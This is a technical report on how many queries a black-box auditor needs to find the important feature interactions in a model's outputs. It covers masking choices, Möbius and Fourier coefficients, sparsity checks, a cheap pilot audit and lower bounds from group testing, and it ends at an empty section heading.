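# How many queries a black-box audit needs to find a model's important feature interactions

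## What the auditor asks and what counts as an interaction

In a black-box audit, the auditor can send inputs to an AI model and read its outputs, but cannot see its weights, training data or internal computations. Most people who use a commercial language model through a website or a programming interface (API) are in this position. Auditors often want to learn which parts of an input produced a particular output, such as which sentences of a medical record led to a diagnosis, or whether an applicant's postcode affected a credit decision. The usual technique is ablation, in which the auditor hides part of the input, sends the rest, and compares the new output with the original.

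Hiding one part at a time misses effects that several parts produce together. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, ran a sentiment classifier on the film review "Her acting never fails to impress" and got a strongly positive score of +0.98. With "never" hidden, the score dropped to −0.96. "Never" and "fails" each push the score down on their own but push it up together. An *interaction* is an effect of a set of features on the output that is not the sum of the effects of the set's smaller subsets.

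An input has n features, and the auditor either keeps or hides each one. A *mask* records these choices as a list of n bits, with 1 for kept and 0 for hidden. A *query* is one call to the model with one masked input. There are 2^n possible masks, which is 64 for the six-word review, few enough to try them all. A long document has too many to try, so the auditor has to infer the important interactions from a small sample of masks. Most of the theory concerns how small that sample can be.

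### Choosing features and hiding them

A feature is any part of the input that the auditor can hide separately. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an algorithm of the same name for finding interactions in long inputs, used words as features for film reviews, sentences for questions about Wikipedia articles, and the 48 cells of a grid for a photograph. Words are usually a better choice than tokens, the fragments into which a language model splits its text, because different models split the same word differently. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Elements", which is two tokens for Llama-2-7B and one for Qwen3-8B. The auditor need not treat the whole prompt as features. Qin and colleagues masked only the words of a multiple-choice question and its options, and kept the surrounding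 template in every query.

Which interactions an audit can find depends on how finely the input is divided into features. If the features are sentences, an interaction between two words in the same sentence becomes part of that sentence's individual effect. This probably explains why, in *Learning to Understand*, interactions improved explanations considerably on a sentiment task with words as features, but less on reading-comprehension questions with sentences as features, where one sentence usually held the whole answer.

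An auditor can hide a feature in text by deleting it, replacing it with other text, or putting a neutral placeholder in its position. *COFT* (2026), which compares a model's behaviour with and without sensitive words in the prompt, argues for the placeholder. Deletion disturbs the syntax, and swapping one identity for another adds a new attribute to the input, while a placeholder leaves the remaining words in their positions. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) compares six ways of hiding a feature from a model that reads both images and text. Three change the image, by filling a region with black, filling it with gray, or blurring it. The other three change the model's attention mask or internal representations, so an auditor with only API access cannot use them. This is a real limitation because black pixels still carry information, and excluding the region from attention avoids that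 problem.

No placeholder is perfectly neutral. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a brain-scan classifier that correctly reported a tumor on the full image but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions, even though the tumor was still visible. This distortion is called missingness bias. The model has rarely or never encountered inputs with missing parts, so its predictions shift for reasons unrelated to the hidden content. The size of the shift depends heavily on the filler. *OmniTrace* (2026) reports that replacing a randomly chosen passage with an averaged internal representation lowered the log-probability of the model's answer by 1.70 nats per token, whichever passage was replaced. This made each token of the answer about five and a half times less likely. Using blank tokens instead lowered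 the log-probability by 0.03 nats.

Retraining the model to handle missing features would help, but an outside auditor cannot do that. Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that needs only the model's output scores. They fit one linear adjustment to those scores so that predictions on masked inputs match, on the whole, the model's predictions on complete ones. They found that the bias grows with the share of features hidden, and recommend separate adjustments for different shares. The interactions an auditor reports therefore depend on the masking method as well as the model, and filling in the hidden features differently could produce a different list.

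### Turning an output into a number

A mask is a list of bits, and the model's output on the masked input may be text, a label or probabilities. The *value function*, written f, turns that output into one number. For a classifier, the usual choice is the logit of a class, which is the raw score the model computes before converting scores into probabilities. Kang and colleagues used the logit of the positive class for film reviews.

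When the model generates text, the auditor first runs the complete input and records the answer. For each masked input, the auditor then measures the probability the model assigns to that answer, typically as the average log-probability per token. If hiding a sentence makes the original answer much less likely, the sentence mattered to it. Single-word answers allow simpler measures. For a true-or-false question to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Kang and colleagues subtracted the log-probability of "False" from that of "True". Qin and colleagues used the log-odds of the correct token, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. All of these measures need log-probabilities, and the audit takes more queries if the interface doesn't return them.

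An interaction is a departure from simple addition, so changing the scale on which the output is measured can create one. Suppose two sentences each add 2 to the log-odds of an answer, starting from −4. The log-odds are −4 with neither sentence, −2 with either one and 0 with both, so the effects add up exactly and there is no interaction. The matching probabilities are about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50. On that scale, the pair raises the probability by 0.28 more than the sum of the two separate effects. Both descriptions are correct, so a list of interactions is meaningful only if the auditor specifies the value function.

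An audit also has to keep the rest of the prompt fixed. Qin and colleagues compared interactions under pairs of prompt templates with the same meaning, for example one with "Answers" and the other with "ANSWERS". In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" changed only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 percent of the strong interactions changed sign or changed substantially in size. A finding therefore applies to one input in one template, and an auditor who wants to describe a model's general behavior must repeat the work on many inputs.

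### AND terms and parity terms

Once f is fixed, there are two standard ways to write it as a sum of contributions from sets of features. Let S be the set of features that a mask keeps, and write f(S) for the resulting value.

The first way uses AND terms. Each set T has a weight M(T), its *Möbius coefficient*, and the weight counts only when the mask keeps every feature in T:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S} M(T), \qquad M(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}f(S).$$

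For a pair of features, the right-hand formula gives f of both, minus f of each one alone, plus f of neither. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) works through this two-feature case, in which subtracting the two separate effects leaves exactly the interaction.

The other way uses parity terms. Here each set T has a *Fourier coefficient* F(T), which enters the sum for every mask, with a plus sign if the mask keeps an even number of T's features and a minus sign if it keeps an odd number:

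$$f(S)=\sum_{T}\sigma(S,T)\,F(T), \qquad F(T)=2^{-n}\sum_{S}\sigma(S,T)\,f(S).$$

Here σ(S,T) is that sign, +1 or −1, and both sums run over all 2^n sets of features. A Möbius coefficient depends only on the 2^|T| masks that keep no features outside T, whereas a Fourier coefficient is an average over all 2^n masks.

An invented example illustrates both. A model answers a question from three sentences. With every sentence hidden, f is 0. Keeping sentence 1 raises the log-odds of the right answer by 4, and keeping all three raises them by a further 8 because together the sentences spell out the reasoning.

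| Set of sentences | f when only these are kept | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1, 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 8 | −1 |

To get the Möbius coefficient of the full set, we start from 12, subtract the values of the three pairs (4, 4 and 0), add those of the single sentences (4, 0 and 0) and subtract the value with nothing kept (0), which gives 8. To get the Fourier coefficient of sentence 1, we sum f over the four masks that hide the sentence (0), subtract the sum over the four that keep it (24) and divide the difference by 8, which gives −3. By convention, a feature that raises the output has a negative Fourier coefficient.

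The Möbius column has two non-zero entries and the Fourier column has eight because an AND of d features takes one Möbius coefficient to represent but 2^d Fourier coefficients. A single bit m equals (1 − (−1)^m)/2, so the AND of d bits is a product of d such factors, and multiplying them out gives one parity term for every subset of the d features. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) base their case for the AND form on this expansion in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*. Conversely, a single parity term over d features expands into 2^d Möbius coefficients.

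An auditor who has one set of coefficients can compute the other without further queries. As Kang and colleagues show in *SPEX*,

$$M(T)=(-2)^{|T|}\sum_{S\supseteq T}F(S).$$

In the table, sentence 1 gives −2 × (−3 + 1 + 1 − 1) = 4, as it should.

*SPEX* argues for the longer Fourier form because random error affects it less. Suppose each of the eight values of f in the table has an independent random error of typical size 0.5. The Möbius coefficient of the full set adds and subtracts all eight, so its typical error is 0.5 × √8, or about 1.4. The matching Fourier coefficient averages them, so its typical error is about 0.18. According to *SPEX*, the earlier Möbius algorithm from *Learning to Understand* failed in practice for this reason. The 2026 paper that went back to the AND form shares several authors with these two papers, and the disagreement is about what to expect of the model and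 the interface. AND terms suit exact answers and local, all-or-nothing effects, while parity terms suit noisy answers.

### What scores for single words leave out

Most explanation tools in use give every feature one score. The best-known score is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. In terms of AND terms it has a short formula, as does its relative, the Banzhaf value:

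$$\text{Shapley}(i)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{M(T)}{|T|}, \qquad \text{Banzhaf}(i)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{M(T)}{2^{|T|-1}}.$$

The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its features and adds up each feature's shares. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) describes it as an average over all the interactions that contain the feature, with less weight on larger ones. In the three-sentence case, each sentence gets about 2.67 of the joint effect of 8. Sentence 1 scores 6.67 in total, and sentences 2 and 3 score 2.67 each. These scores don't show that sentences 2 and 3 have no effect unless all three sentences are present.

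Rounded numbers show this loss in the film review. Suppose "never" and "fails" each have a Möbius coefficient of −1, the pair has a coefficient of +3, and every other word is ignored. Both words together then score +1, and hiding either one gives −1, close to what the real classifier did. Each word's Shapley value is −1 + 3/2 = +0.5, and its Banzhaf value is the same. A model in which each word simply adds 0.5, with no interaction, has the same Shapley values, so "never" and "fails" look like words of mild praise in both models. Yet hiding "never" leaves the second model at +0.5, while the first falls to −1. *SPEX* reports that real single-word methods also credited positive sentiment to "never" and to "fails" separately in this sentence.

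The loss matters when the auditor wants to know why a model went wrong. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem, the ethical puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley. In their version the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model answered wrongly 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values, attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX had found a strong interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. The comparison is incomplete without a test that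 replaces only "pulling" and "lever", but the result is consistent with the model matching the combined vocabulary to the famous puzzle and giving the stock answer.

Researchers have also defined many scores for pairs and larger sets, such as Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) notes that every such score for pairs in the literature is a weighted sum of Möbius coefficients, so an auditor who knows the coefficients can compute whichever score a reader prefers without more queries.

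### Sparsity, degree and faithfulness

If any of the 2^n coefficients could be large, the auditor would have to try every mask. Structure in the coefficients makes the problem tractable. A function is *s-sparse* if at most s of its coefficients differ from zero, and it has *degree* d if no set with a non-zero coefficient contains more than d features. The three-sentence function has degree 3 in both forms, but its sparsity is 2 when counted in AND terms and 8 when counted in parity terms, so a value of s is clear only when the form is stated. Real models are never exactly sparse because they have many tiny coefficients, so in practice s counts only the coefficients that are not negligible. The evidence that language models are sparse in this sense is empirical. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), among other works, finds that a compact set of strong interactions dominates their predictions.

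Some measure has to say whether the s recovered interactions are enough. *Faithfulness*, written R², compares the true f with the approximation f̂ that the recovered interactions produce:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\big(\hat f(S)-f(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S\big(f(S)-\bar f\big)^2},$$

where f̄ is the average of f and both sums run over all masks. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the approximation does no better than guessing the average every time. Since nobody can sum over 2^n masks, researchers estimate R² on random ones that they did not use for fitting: 10,000 per input in *SPEX*, and 1,000 in the work of Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, on a cheaper successor to that algorithm.

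R² is easy to calculate from Fourier coefficients because the share of variation each one explains is proportional to its square. The squares in the three-sentence table add up to 15, excluding the coefficient for the empty set, which only sets the average. The single sentences account for 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 of that. The best explanation with one score per sentence therefore has an R² of 11/15, or about 0.73, and more queries cannot raise it.

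### Kinds of answer and the order of queries

So far the value function has returned a number. If the auditor sees that number, we call it a *numerical answer*. Sometimes the auditor learns only whether something changed, which we call a *yes-or-no answer*. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) includes a test of this type, which removes some words from a prompt, such as a planted hint that the answer is B, and checks whether the model's answer changes.

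An auditor who sees only yes-or-no answers can miss an interaction completely. In the three-sentence case, suppose the answer is "yes" whenever f is above zero. Every mask that keeps sentence 1 then returns "yes", and all the others return "no". A model in which sentence 1 adds 4 and nothing else matters would give the same eight answers, so the auditor can't detect the joint effect of 8, even though it is twice as large as the effect of sentence 1 alone. If the auditor could move the threshold from 0 to 5, only the full set would return "yes", which would reveal the joint effect but hide the separate effect of sentence 1. Numerical answers include both effects, because each answer is the sum of every Möbius coefficient whose set the mask keeps.

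The auditor also has to decide when to choose the masks. In a *non-adaptive* design, the auditor chooses all the masks before seeing any answers, so every query can run at the same time. In an *adaptive* design, the auditor uses earlier answers to choose later masks. Suppose the auditor hides the second half of a document and the output of f does not change. Unless several effects happen to cancel, no interaction involves that half, and the auditor can stop testing it. Adaptive designs take longer because later queries have to wait for earlier answers. Ten thousand queries at two seconds each take more than five and a half hours one after another, but a few minutes in parallel. Many designs fall between these extremes and work in *rounds*, batches of queries that the auditor sends together before looking at the answers. Erginbas and colleagues present one algorithm that chooses each mask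 using all earlier answers and another that works in rounds but needs more queries.

### A running example with 100 sentences

To compare methods, this report uses a document of n = 100 sentences with a question attached, where s = 50 interactions drive the output and each involves at most d = 3 sentences. These figures are close to those in existing research. In HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the examples that Kang and colleagues used needed at most three sentences to answer, and one had 128 sentences. If the 50 interactions are AND terms, a method that works with parity terms has to find up to 351 coefficients, seven for the non-empty subsets of each triple and one for the empty set, which all the triples share.

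Trying every mask would take 2^100 queries, about 1.27 × 10^30. At a million queries per second that is some forty quadrillion years.

The limit on degree reduces the count to 166,751 candidates, made up of the empty set, 100 single sentences, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. In principle the auditor can check them all with exactly that many queries, by sending each set of up to three sentences with the rest of the document hidden, because the Möbius coefficient of a set depends only on masks that keep nothing outside it. But every one of those queries hides at least 97 of the 100 sentences, and missingness bias is worst when most of the input is hidden. Subtracting answers to compute the coefficients also magnifies any error in them, and at least 99.9 percent of the candidates have no effect worth finding. Allowing interactions of up to five sentences raises the count to 79,375,496, and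 a document of 1,000 sentences has 166,667,501 candidates even with the limit at three.

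## Checking that few small interactions drive the output

An auditor can use far fewer than 166,751 queries only if few interactions matter (small s) and each involves few sentences (small d). The trained models that researchers have examined meet both conditions on many inputs. But the direct evidence comes from short inputs, so an auditor with a long document should test whether both conditions hold before running a full audit.

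### Evidence from every mask of a short input

The most direct check is to query all 2^n masks, compute every coefficient and count the large ones. Kang and colleagues did this in 2024 for a decision-tree program that diagnosed breast cancer and for two versions of BERT, an early language model, one that rated film reviews and one that answered multiple-choice questions. Each input had about 20 features, and so about a million Möbius coefficients. In all three tasks, a few thousand coefficients brought R² close to 1, and coefficients for small sets of features were nearly always enough. A few thousand is well under 1 percent of a million, but many times the 50 in the running example. Twenty features have only 6,196 subsets of up to four features, so these results are stronger evidence that the important interactions involve few features than that there are few such interactions.

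Studies from 2026 repeat the check on newer open models. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* covers Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, among others. It picks ten meaningful words from each prompt, leaves the rest of the text in place, and runs all 1,024 masks of those words. It describes the output with AND terms as well as OR terms, which count when the mask keeps at least one of their words. OR terms suit redundant evidence, such as "terrible" and "awful" in the same review. Ten words allow 2,048 AND and OR terms in total, of which typically 50 to 150 had a noticeable effect.

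A complete list of terms can reproduce any function, so a close match is evidence of sparsity only when the list is short. Qin and colleagues found that the strongest 3 to 5 percent of terms matched the model's output on all masks with little error. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports a steep drop from a few strong terms to many negligible ones in Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models.

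These percentages do not carry over to long inputs, since three percent of the possible AND terms among 100 sentences is about 4 × 10^28. Exhaustive checks are impractical for such inputs because each extra feature doubles the number of queries, and 30 features already require more than a billion. The ten-word tests also keep the surrounding text fixed, so an interaction between a chosen word and an unchosen one looks like an effect of the chosen word alone. A long document in which everything can vary may well have larger s and d. Zhang and colleagues report that fewer than ten text segments are often enough to explain a language model's prediction, which is encouraging, but the auditor would still have to find those segments.

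Many of the terms in these lists are also weak and unstable. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* compared pairs of models on the same prompt and found that the two models shared 2 to 22 interactions, while 58 to 78 appeared in only one of them. The unshared interactions involved more words, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled. The paper treats them as noise, but an auditor of a single model still has to count them towards s, because effects that cancel on the complete input may not cancel once some words are missing. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning first removed many interactions of this kind, typically within 1,000 steps, and then gradually added new ones. A heavily fine-tuned model may therefore be harder to audit than a lightly tuned one.

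### Evidence from long inputs

For long inputs, researchers fit a sparse function to the model's answers on some masks and test its predictions on others. Butler and colleagues did this for film reviews of 256 to 512 words, rated by a small classifier, and for captioned images with 60 to 85 features, scored by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On both tasks, the largest 200 or so Fourier coefficients of the fitted function predicted about as well as the whole function. The running example has at most 351 parity terms, which is the same order of magnitude. But neither model generates text, and Butler and colleagues don't give this figure for the question-answering tasks on which they ran Llama models.

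An explanation can also have a high R² on random masks while omitting a large interaction of high degree. Suppose one sentence adds 4 to the output and ten other sentences together add 8, but only when all ten are present. A mask that keeps each sentence with probability one half has a 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping all ten. The joint effect then accounts for about 1.5 percent of the variation, so an explanation that omits it still has an R² of 0.985, even though the joint effect is twice as large as the other effect on the complete document.

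### Large interactions usually come with their subsets

Sparsity limits the number of interactions, and hierarchy helps an auditor find them. In a hierarchical function, a set with a large coefficient also has subsets with large coefficients, so an auditor who finds strong single sentences and pairs knows which triples to try.

Butler and colleagues measure this with the *Direct Subset Rate*. Take the k largest Fourier coefficients and call the collection of their sets 𝓕. For each set in 𝓕, remove one feature at a time and record the share of the resulting smaller sets that are also in 𝓕. The rate is the average of these shares:

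$$\text{DSR}(f,k)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{S\in\mathcal F}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf 1\{S\setminus\{i\}\in\mathcal F\},$$

where the empty set counts as 1. Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. Removing the only feature from {1} or {2} leaves the empty set, which is on the list, so each scores 1. Removing 3 from {1, 3} leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing 1 leaves {3}, which isn't, so this set scores ½. The rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4 = 7/8.

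Butler and colleagues took 20 samples from each of the two tasks and ran SPEX until R² exceeded 0.9. The rate was above 80 percent for every list length they plotted. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because single features score 1 whenever the empty set is on the list. A list of 200 sets made up of the empty set, 160 single features and 39 completely isolated larger sets would also score above 80 percent. A stricter measure counts a set only if the auditor can build it up one feature at a time without leaving the list. It was close to 100 percent on both tasks, which rules out a list like that. The strictest measure, which requires every subset to be on the list, was lower and fell as the list grew.

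Part of this hierarchy comes from the choice of parity terms. A single AND term over three features has eight parity coefficients of equal size, one for every subset, so its Direct Subset Rate is 1 even if no smaller AND term exists. The three-sentence function from the previous section has a rate of 1 in parity terms, but a rate of 0 when calculated from its two Möbius coefficients, for {1} and {1, 2, 3}. High rates therefore favor methods that search for parity terms, but they are little evidence of whether the subsets of an AND term also appear as AND terms.

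### Three rules that break the assumption

Some simple rules have no short description in at least one form, and a few have no short description in any form. The table gives the number of non-zero terms, including any constant.

| Rule | AND terms | OR terms | Parity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of 10 sentences present | 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| any of 10 sentences present | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 |
| parity of 10 sentences | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
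| at least 10 of 100 present | over 10^30 | about 2 × 10^12 | over 10^29 |

In a parity rule, hiding any one of the ten sentences flips the output. The rule is as sparse as possible because it has only one parity term, but that term includes all ten sentences, so its degree is 10. An explanation limited to interactions among at most three sentences therefore has an R² of 0, however many queries the auditor makes. Short parities do occur in language. With the rounded numbers used earlier for "never" and "fails", the parity term for the pair accounts for 82 percent of the variation. Long parities are probably rare, since Butler and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, favor functions of low degree. When they simulated a function made of ten random parity terms of five features each, the boosted decision trees that had done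 well on hierarchical functions predicted it poorly.

Redundant evidence is a more likely problem. Suppose ten documents in a prompt state the same fact, and the model answers correctly if it can read any one of them. Hiding one document changes nothing, and a random mask that keeps each document with probability one half hides all ten only once in 1,024 times. The output therefore hardly varies, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that none of the documents matters. The simplest remedy is to treat passages that repeat a fact as one feature and hide them together.

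The hardest case is a threshold, such as a model that flags a customer file once it contains at least 10 complaints out of a possible 100. Each of the 17 trillion sets of ten complaints has a Möbius coefficient of 1, and every larger set also has a non-zero coefficient. An auditor who keeps each complaint with probability one half will practically never keep fewer than ten, so the output looks constant. Using the log-odds as the value function sometimes solves this. If each complaint adds a fixed amount to the log-odds and only the final label depends on a threshold, the log-odds are a sum of 100 separate effects with no interactions. If the log-odds themselves jump at ten complaints, no short list of interactions will describe them, and the auditor does better to report how the output depends on the number of complaints.

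### Sparsity depends on the form and the masking

As the table shows, a value of s means little unless the auditor says which terms it counts. This also applies to the figure of 50 to 150 interactions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* obtained it by splitting each output into an AND part and an OR part, and tuning the split to minimize the total size of all the coefficients. With 1,024 outputs and 2,048 possible coefficients, many splits fit exactly, and this method looks for a sparse one. An algorithm that uses only AND terms or only parity terms may need a much longer list for the same model.

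The auditor can switch forms without making new queries. Butler and colleagues give a formula that turns Fourier coefficients into OR coefficients, much like the one for Möbius coefficients. Qin and colleagues prove that an OR term is, apart from its sign, an AND term with the roles of "kept" and "hidden" reversed. In the enumeration at the end of the previous section, the auditor sent at most three sentences at a time and hid everything else. With the roles reversed, the auditor sends the document with at most three sentences missing, which is much closer to what the model normally reads. An AND of three sentences then becomes seven OR terms, which is a manageable number. The auditor still can't detect redundancy among four or more passages, because hiding three never removes all the copies.

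The placeholder for hidden text also matters. Qin and colleagues replaced hidden words with the model's token for unknown words or, if it had none, usually its padding token. They argue that this removes a word's meaning without making the input unnatural. That is plausible for a few words in a complete sentence, but much less so for a document in which 50 of 100 sentences are placeholders, where missingness bias is stronger. For example, once too much text is missing, a model might output a request for more information instead of an answer. Such a threshold rule on the number of hidden sentences would add a huge number of small interactions unrelated to the document's content. A different placeholder, or masks that hide less, may remove them.

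### A cheap pilot

About 400 queries are enough to detect most of these problems in a document of 100 sentences. The auditor sends the complete document, a version with every sentence hidden, and 150 versions with random masks that keep each sentence with probability one half. The auditor also sends a variant of each random mask, made by redrawing the choice to keep or hide each sentence with probability 0.1, which changes about five of the choices. The remaining 100 or so masks keep 10, 25, 75 or 90 percent of the sentences.

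The auditor can use these pairs to measure degree without identifying any interactions. A parity term over t sentences contributes to the correlation between the model's answers to paired masks in proportion to 0.9^t. The correlation is 0.90 if every sentence acts separately, 0.84 for an AND of three sentences, 0.73 for a parity of three and 0.35 for a parity of ten. With 150 pairs, the typical error is about 0.02 for correlations near 0.90 and larger for lower ones. Random variation in the model's answers also lowers the correlation, so the auditor should send a few masks twice to measure that variation.

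To test sparsity, the auditor fits a model to 100 of the mask pairs and predicts the answers for the other 50. Both masks in a pair have to stay on the same side of this split, because they are nearly identical and separating them would make the predictions look too good. The auditor can use the lasso, a regression that penalizes the total size of the coefficients and so sets most of them to zero. The fit can start with the 100 single sentences and then add the 105 pairs and 455 triples among the 15 strongest sentences. This shortcut relies on hierarchy. With 100 held-out masks, an R² of 0.8 has a typical error of about 0.04.

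A high held-out score with a few dozen terms suggests that few small interactions drive the output. If the fit matches the 200 masks it was fitted to but predicts held-out masks badly, s may be too large, or the auditor may have too few masks. When Butler and colleagues compared methods on text and images, they used at least 2n log₂ n masks per input, which is about 1,330 for 100 sentences. Repeating the fit with half the data helps to distinguish the two causes. If s is small, adding masks makes the estimates of the same terms more precise and raises the score, but if s is large, each fit produces a different list of terms. Signs that d is too large are a low correlation between partners, a score that keeps improving when the fit allows sets of four or five sentences, and a poor prediction for the complete document. A poor prediction for the complete document can also mean that the model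 treats heavily masked text differently.

The auditor can also use the masks with other proportions to check for sparsity. Zhang and colleagues list three conditions that together guarantee sparse AND interactions. No interaction may exceed a certain size, the average output must rise as the mask keeps more features, and it must not fall too steeply as the mask keeps fewer. For the third condition, the average output with k′ features, measured from the fully hidden input, must be at least (k′/k)^p times the average with k, for some fixed p. The auditor can test the last two conditions by plotting the average output against the proportion kept. A parity over all the sentences breaks the second condition because the average goes up and down. The threshold rule breaks the third because nine complaints give 0 and ten give 1. Redundant evidence meets both conditions, so the auditor should look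 for repeated passages separately.

If the pilot fails, the auditor can divide the document into paragraphs instead of sentences, which lowers n and turns interactions within a paragraph into single effects. The auditor can also vary only ten sentences and keep the rest fixed. This takes 1,024 queries and does not assume sparsity, but it covers only those ten sentences.

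## The smallest number of queries any method could use

If a pilot suggests that s and d are small, the auditor can calculate, before choosing a method, the smallest number of queries that could be enough. The calculation compares the number of initially possible explanations with the number that the model's answers can distinguish.

### Finding the relevant features

In the simplest case, k of the n sentences are relevant and the auditor only wants to know which ones. Each query hides some sentences, and the output changes exactly when at least one of the hidden sentences is relevant. This is a *group testing* problem. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) traces the subject to the screening of US army recruits for syphilis in the 1940s. A laboratory could mix blood from many recruits and test the mixture once, and a negative result cleared all of them.

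An audit that gets T yes-or-no answers can produce at most 2^T patterns of answers. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k sentences from n, and the auditor cannot distinguish two choices that produce the same pattern. So 2^T must be at least C(n, k), and T must be at least log₂ C(n, k). For n = 100 and k = 5, there are 75,287,520 choices. Twenty-six answers allow only 67,108,864 patterns, so the auditor needs at least 27 queries. Adaptive designs face the same limit, because T answers form at most 2^T patterns however the auditor chooses the masks.

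With fewer queries, the auditor can still guess. Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge (2013), in *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing*, proved that the chance of naming the right set after T queries is at most 2^T/C(n, k) if all sets are equally likely. When several sets fit the answers, the auditor can only pick one, so each pattern of answers leads to the correct choice for at most one set. The chance is at most 89 percent with 26 queries, 45 percent with 25 and 1.4 percent with 20.

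An adaptive method can come close to this lower bound: in the same example, it is guaranteed to need at most 31 queries. In other cases the true minimum is well above the counting bound. If a design fixes all its masks in advance and must never be wrong, the number of queries it needs grows roughly as k². For up to 20 relevant features among 1,000, a bound that Aldridge and colleagues quote implies at least 346 queries, while counting gives 138. Allowing a small chance of error removes much of this gap.

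Group testing also stops helping when many features are relevant. If k is at least 0.369n, no method that must always be right, even an adaptive one, beats testing the features one at a time. The running example is above this threshold, because 50 randomly chosen triples would involve about 78 of the 100 sentences. An auditor who only wanted to know which sentences matter could hide them one by one.

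### Finding interactions from numerical answers

There are far more possible sets of interactions than sets of relevant sentences, but a numerical answer can carry more information than a "yes" or "no". Erginbas and colleagues derive a lower bound that accounts for both. They consider functions with s AND terms of at most d features each, where every coefficient is a whole number from 1 to s.

They start by counting these functions. Let N be the number of sets of at most d features, which is at least (n/d)^d. There are C(N, s) ways to choose the s sets and s^s ways to assign their coefficients. The number of bits needed to single out one function is therefore

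$$\log_2\!\left(s^s\binom{N}{s}\right)\ \ge\ s\log_2 s+s\log_2\frac{N}{s}\ =\ s\log_2 N\ \ge\ sd\log_2\frac{n}{d}.$$

For n = 100, s = 50 and d = 3, the last expression is 150 × log₂(33.3), or about 759 bits.

Next they bound the information in one answer. Each answer is a sum of at most s coefficients, none larger than s, so it is a whole number between 0 and s². It carries at most log₂(s² + 1) bits, which is less than 2 log₂ s + 1. In the running example that is about 12.3 bits. Dividing one quantity by the other gives the smallest possible number of queries q:

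$$q\ \ge\ \frac{sd\log_2(n/d)}{2\log_2 s+1}\ \approx\ \frac{759}{12.3}\ \approx\ 61.8,$$

so no method can guarantee success with fewer than 62 queries.

The derivation rounds several quantities to get a simple formula. With the exact number of candidate sets, 166,751, identifying the function takes about 935 bits, and the floor rises to 83 queries. It rises further because a method that can handle coefficients from 1 to 50 must also work when all 50 coefficients equal 1. Identifying one of these functions takes only 653 bits, but each answer is then the number of interactions that survive the mask. That number lies between 0 and 50 and carries at most 5.67 bits, so the floor is 116 queries. A fixed design needs more, because answers near the middle of the range are much more likely than answers near the ends. If the 50 sets are chosen at random, an answer to a fixed mask carries at most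 about 3.9 bits on average, so a fixed design needs at least 169 queries.

The theorem applies to deterministic methods that must recover every function in the class exactly, using exact answers. The bound still holds when coefficients can be any real numbers, because a method that recovers every sparse function must also recover those with whole-number coefficients. It may not hold for a method that only has to recover some sparse functions. For example, if the auditor knew that the 50 coefficients were 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a single exact answer would show which of the 50 interactions had survived the mask. No real interface is that precise, and noise in the answers increases the number of queries needed. Choosing masks at random hardly helps. Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2014) proved in *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* that, for yes-or-no answers, a randomized method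 with a success rate of at least 75 percent can beat the counting bound by at most one query.

For numerical answers, the counting bound is roughly the number of queries needed. Bshouty and Mazzawi proved in *Optimal Query Complexity for Reconstructing Hypergraphs* (2010) that when d is constant and the coefficients are whole numbers of limited size, some fixed designs match the bound up to a constant factor. But Erginbas and colleagues point out that many results of this kind only prove that good masks exist, without giving an efficient way to find them or to work out the interactions from the answers. Their own adaptive algorithm is practical and comes within a factor of about log s of the bound.

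### Yes-or-no answers and overlapping interactions

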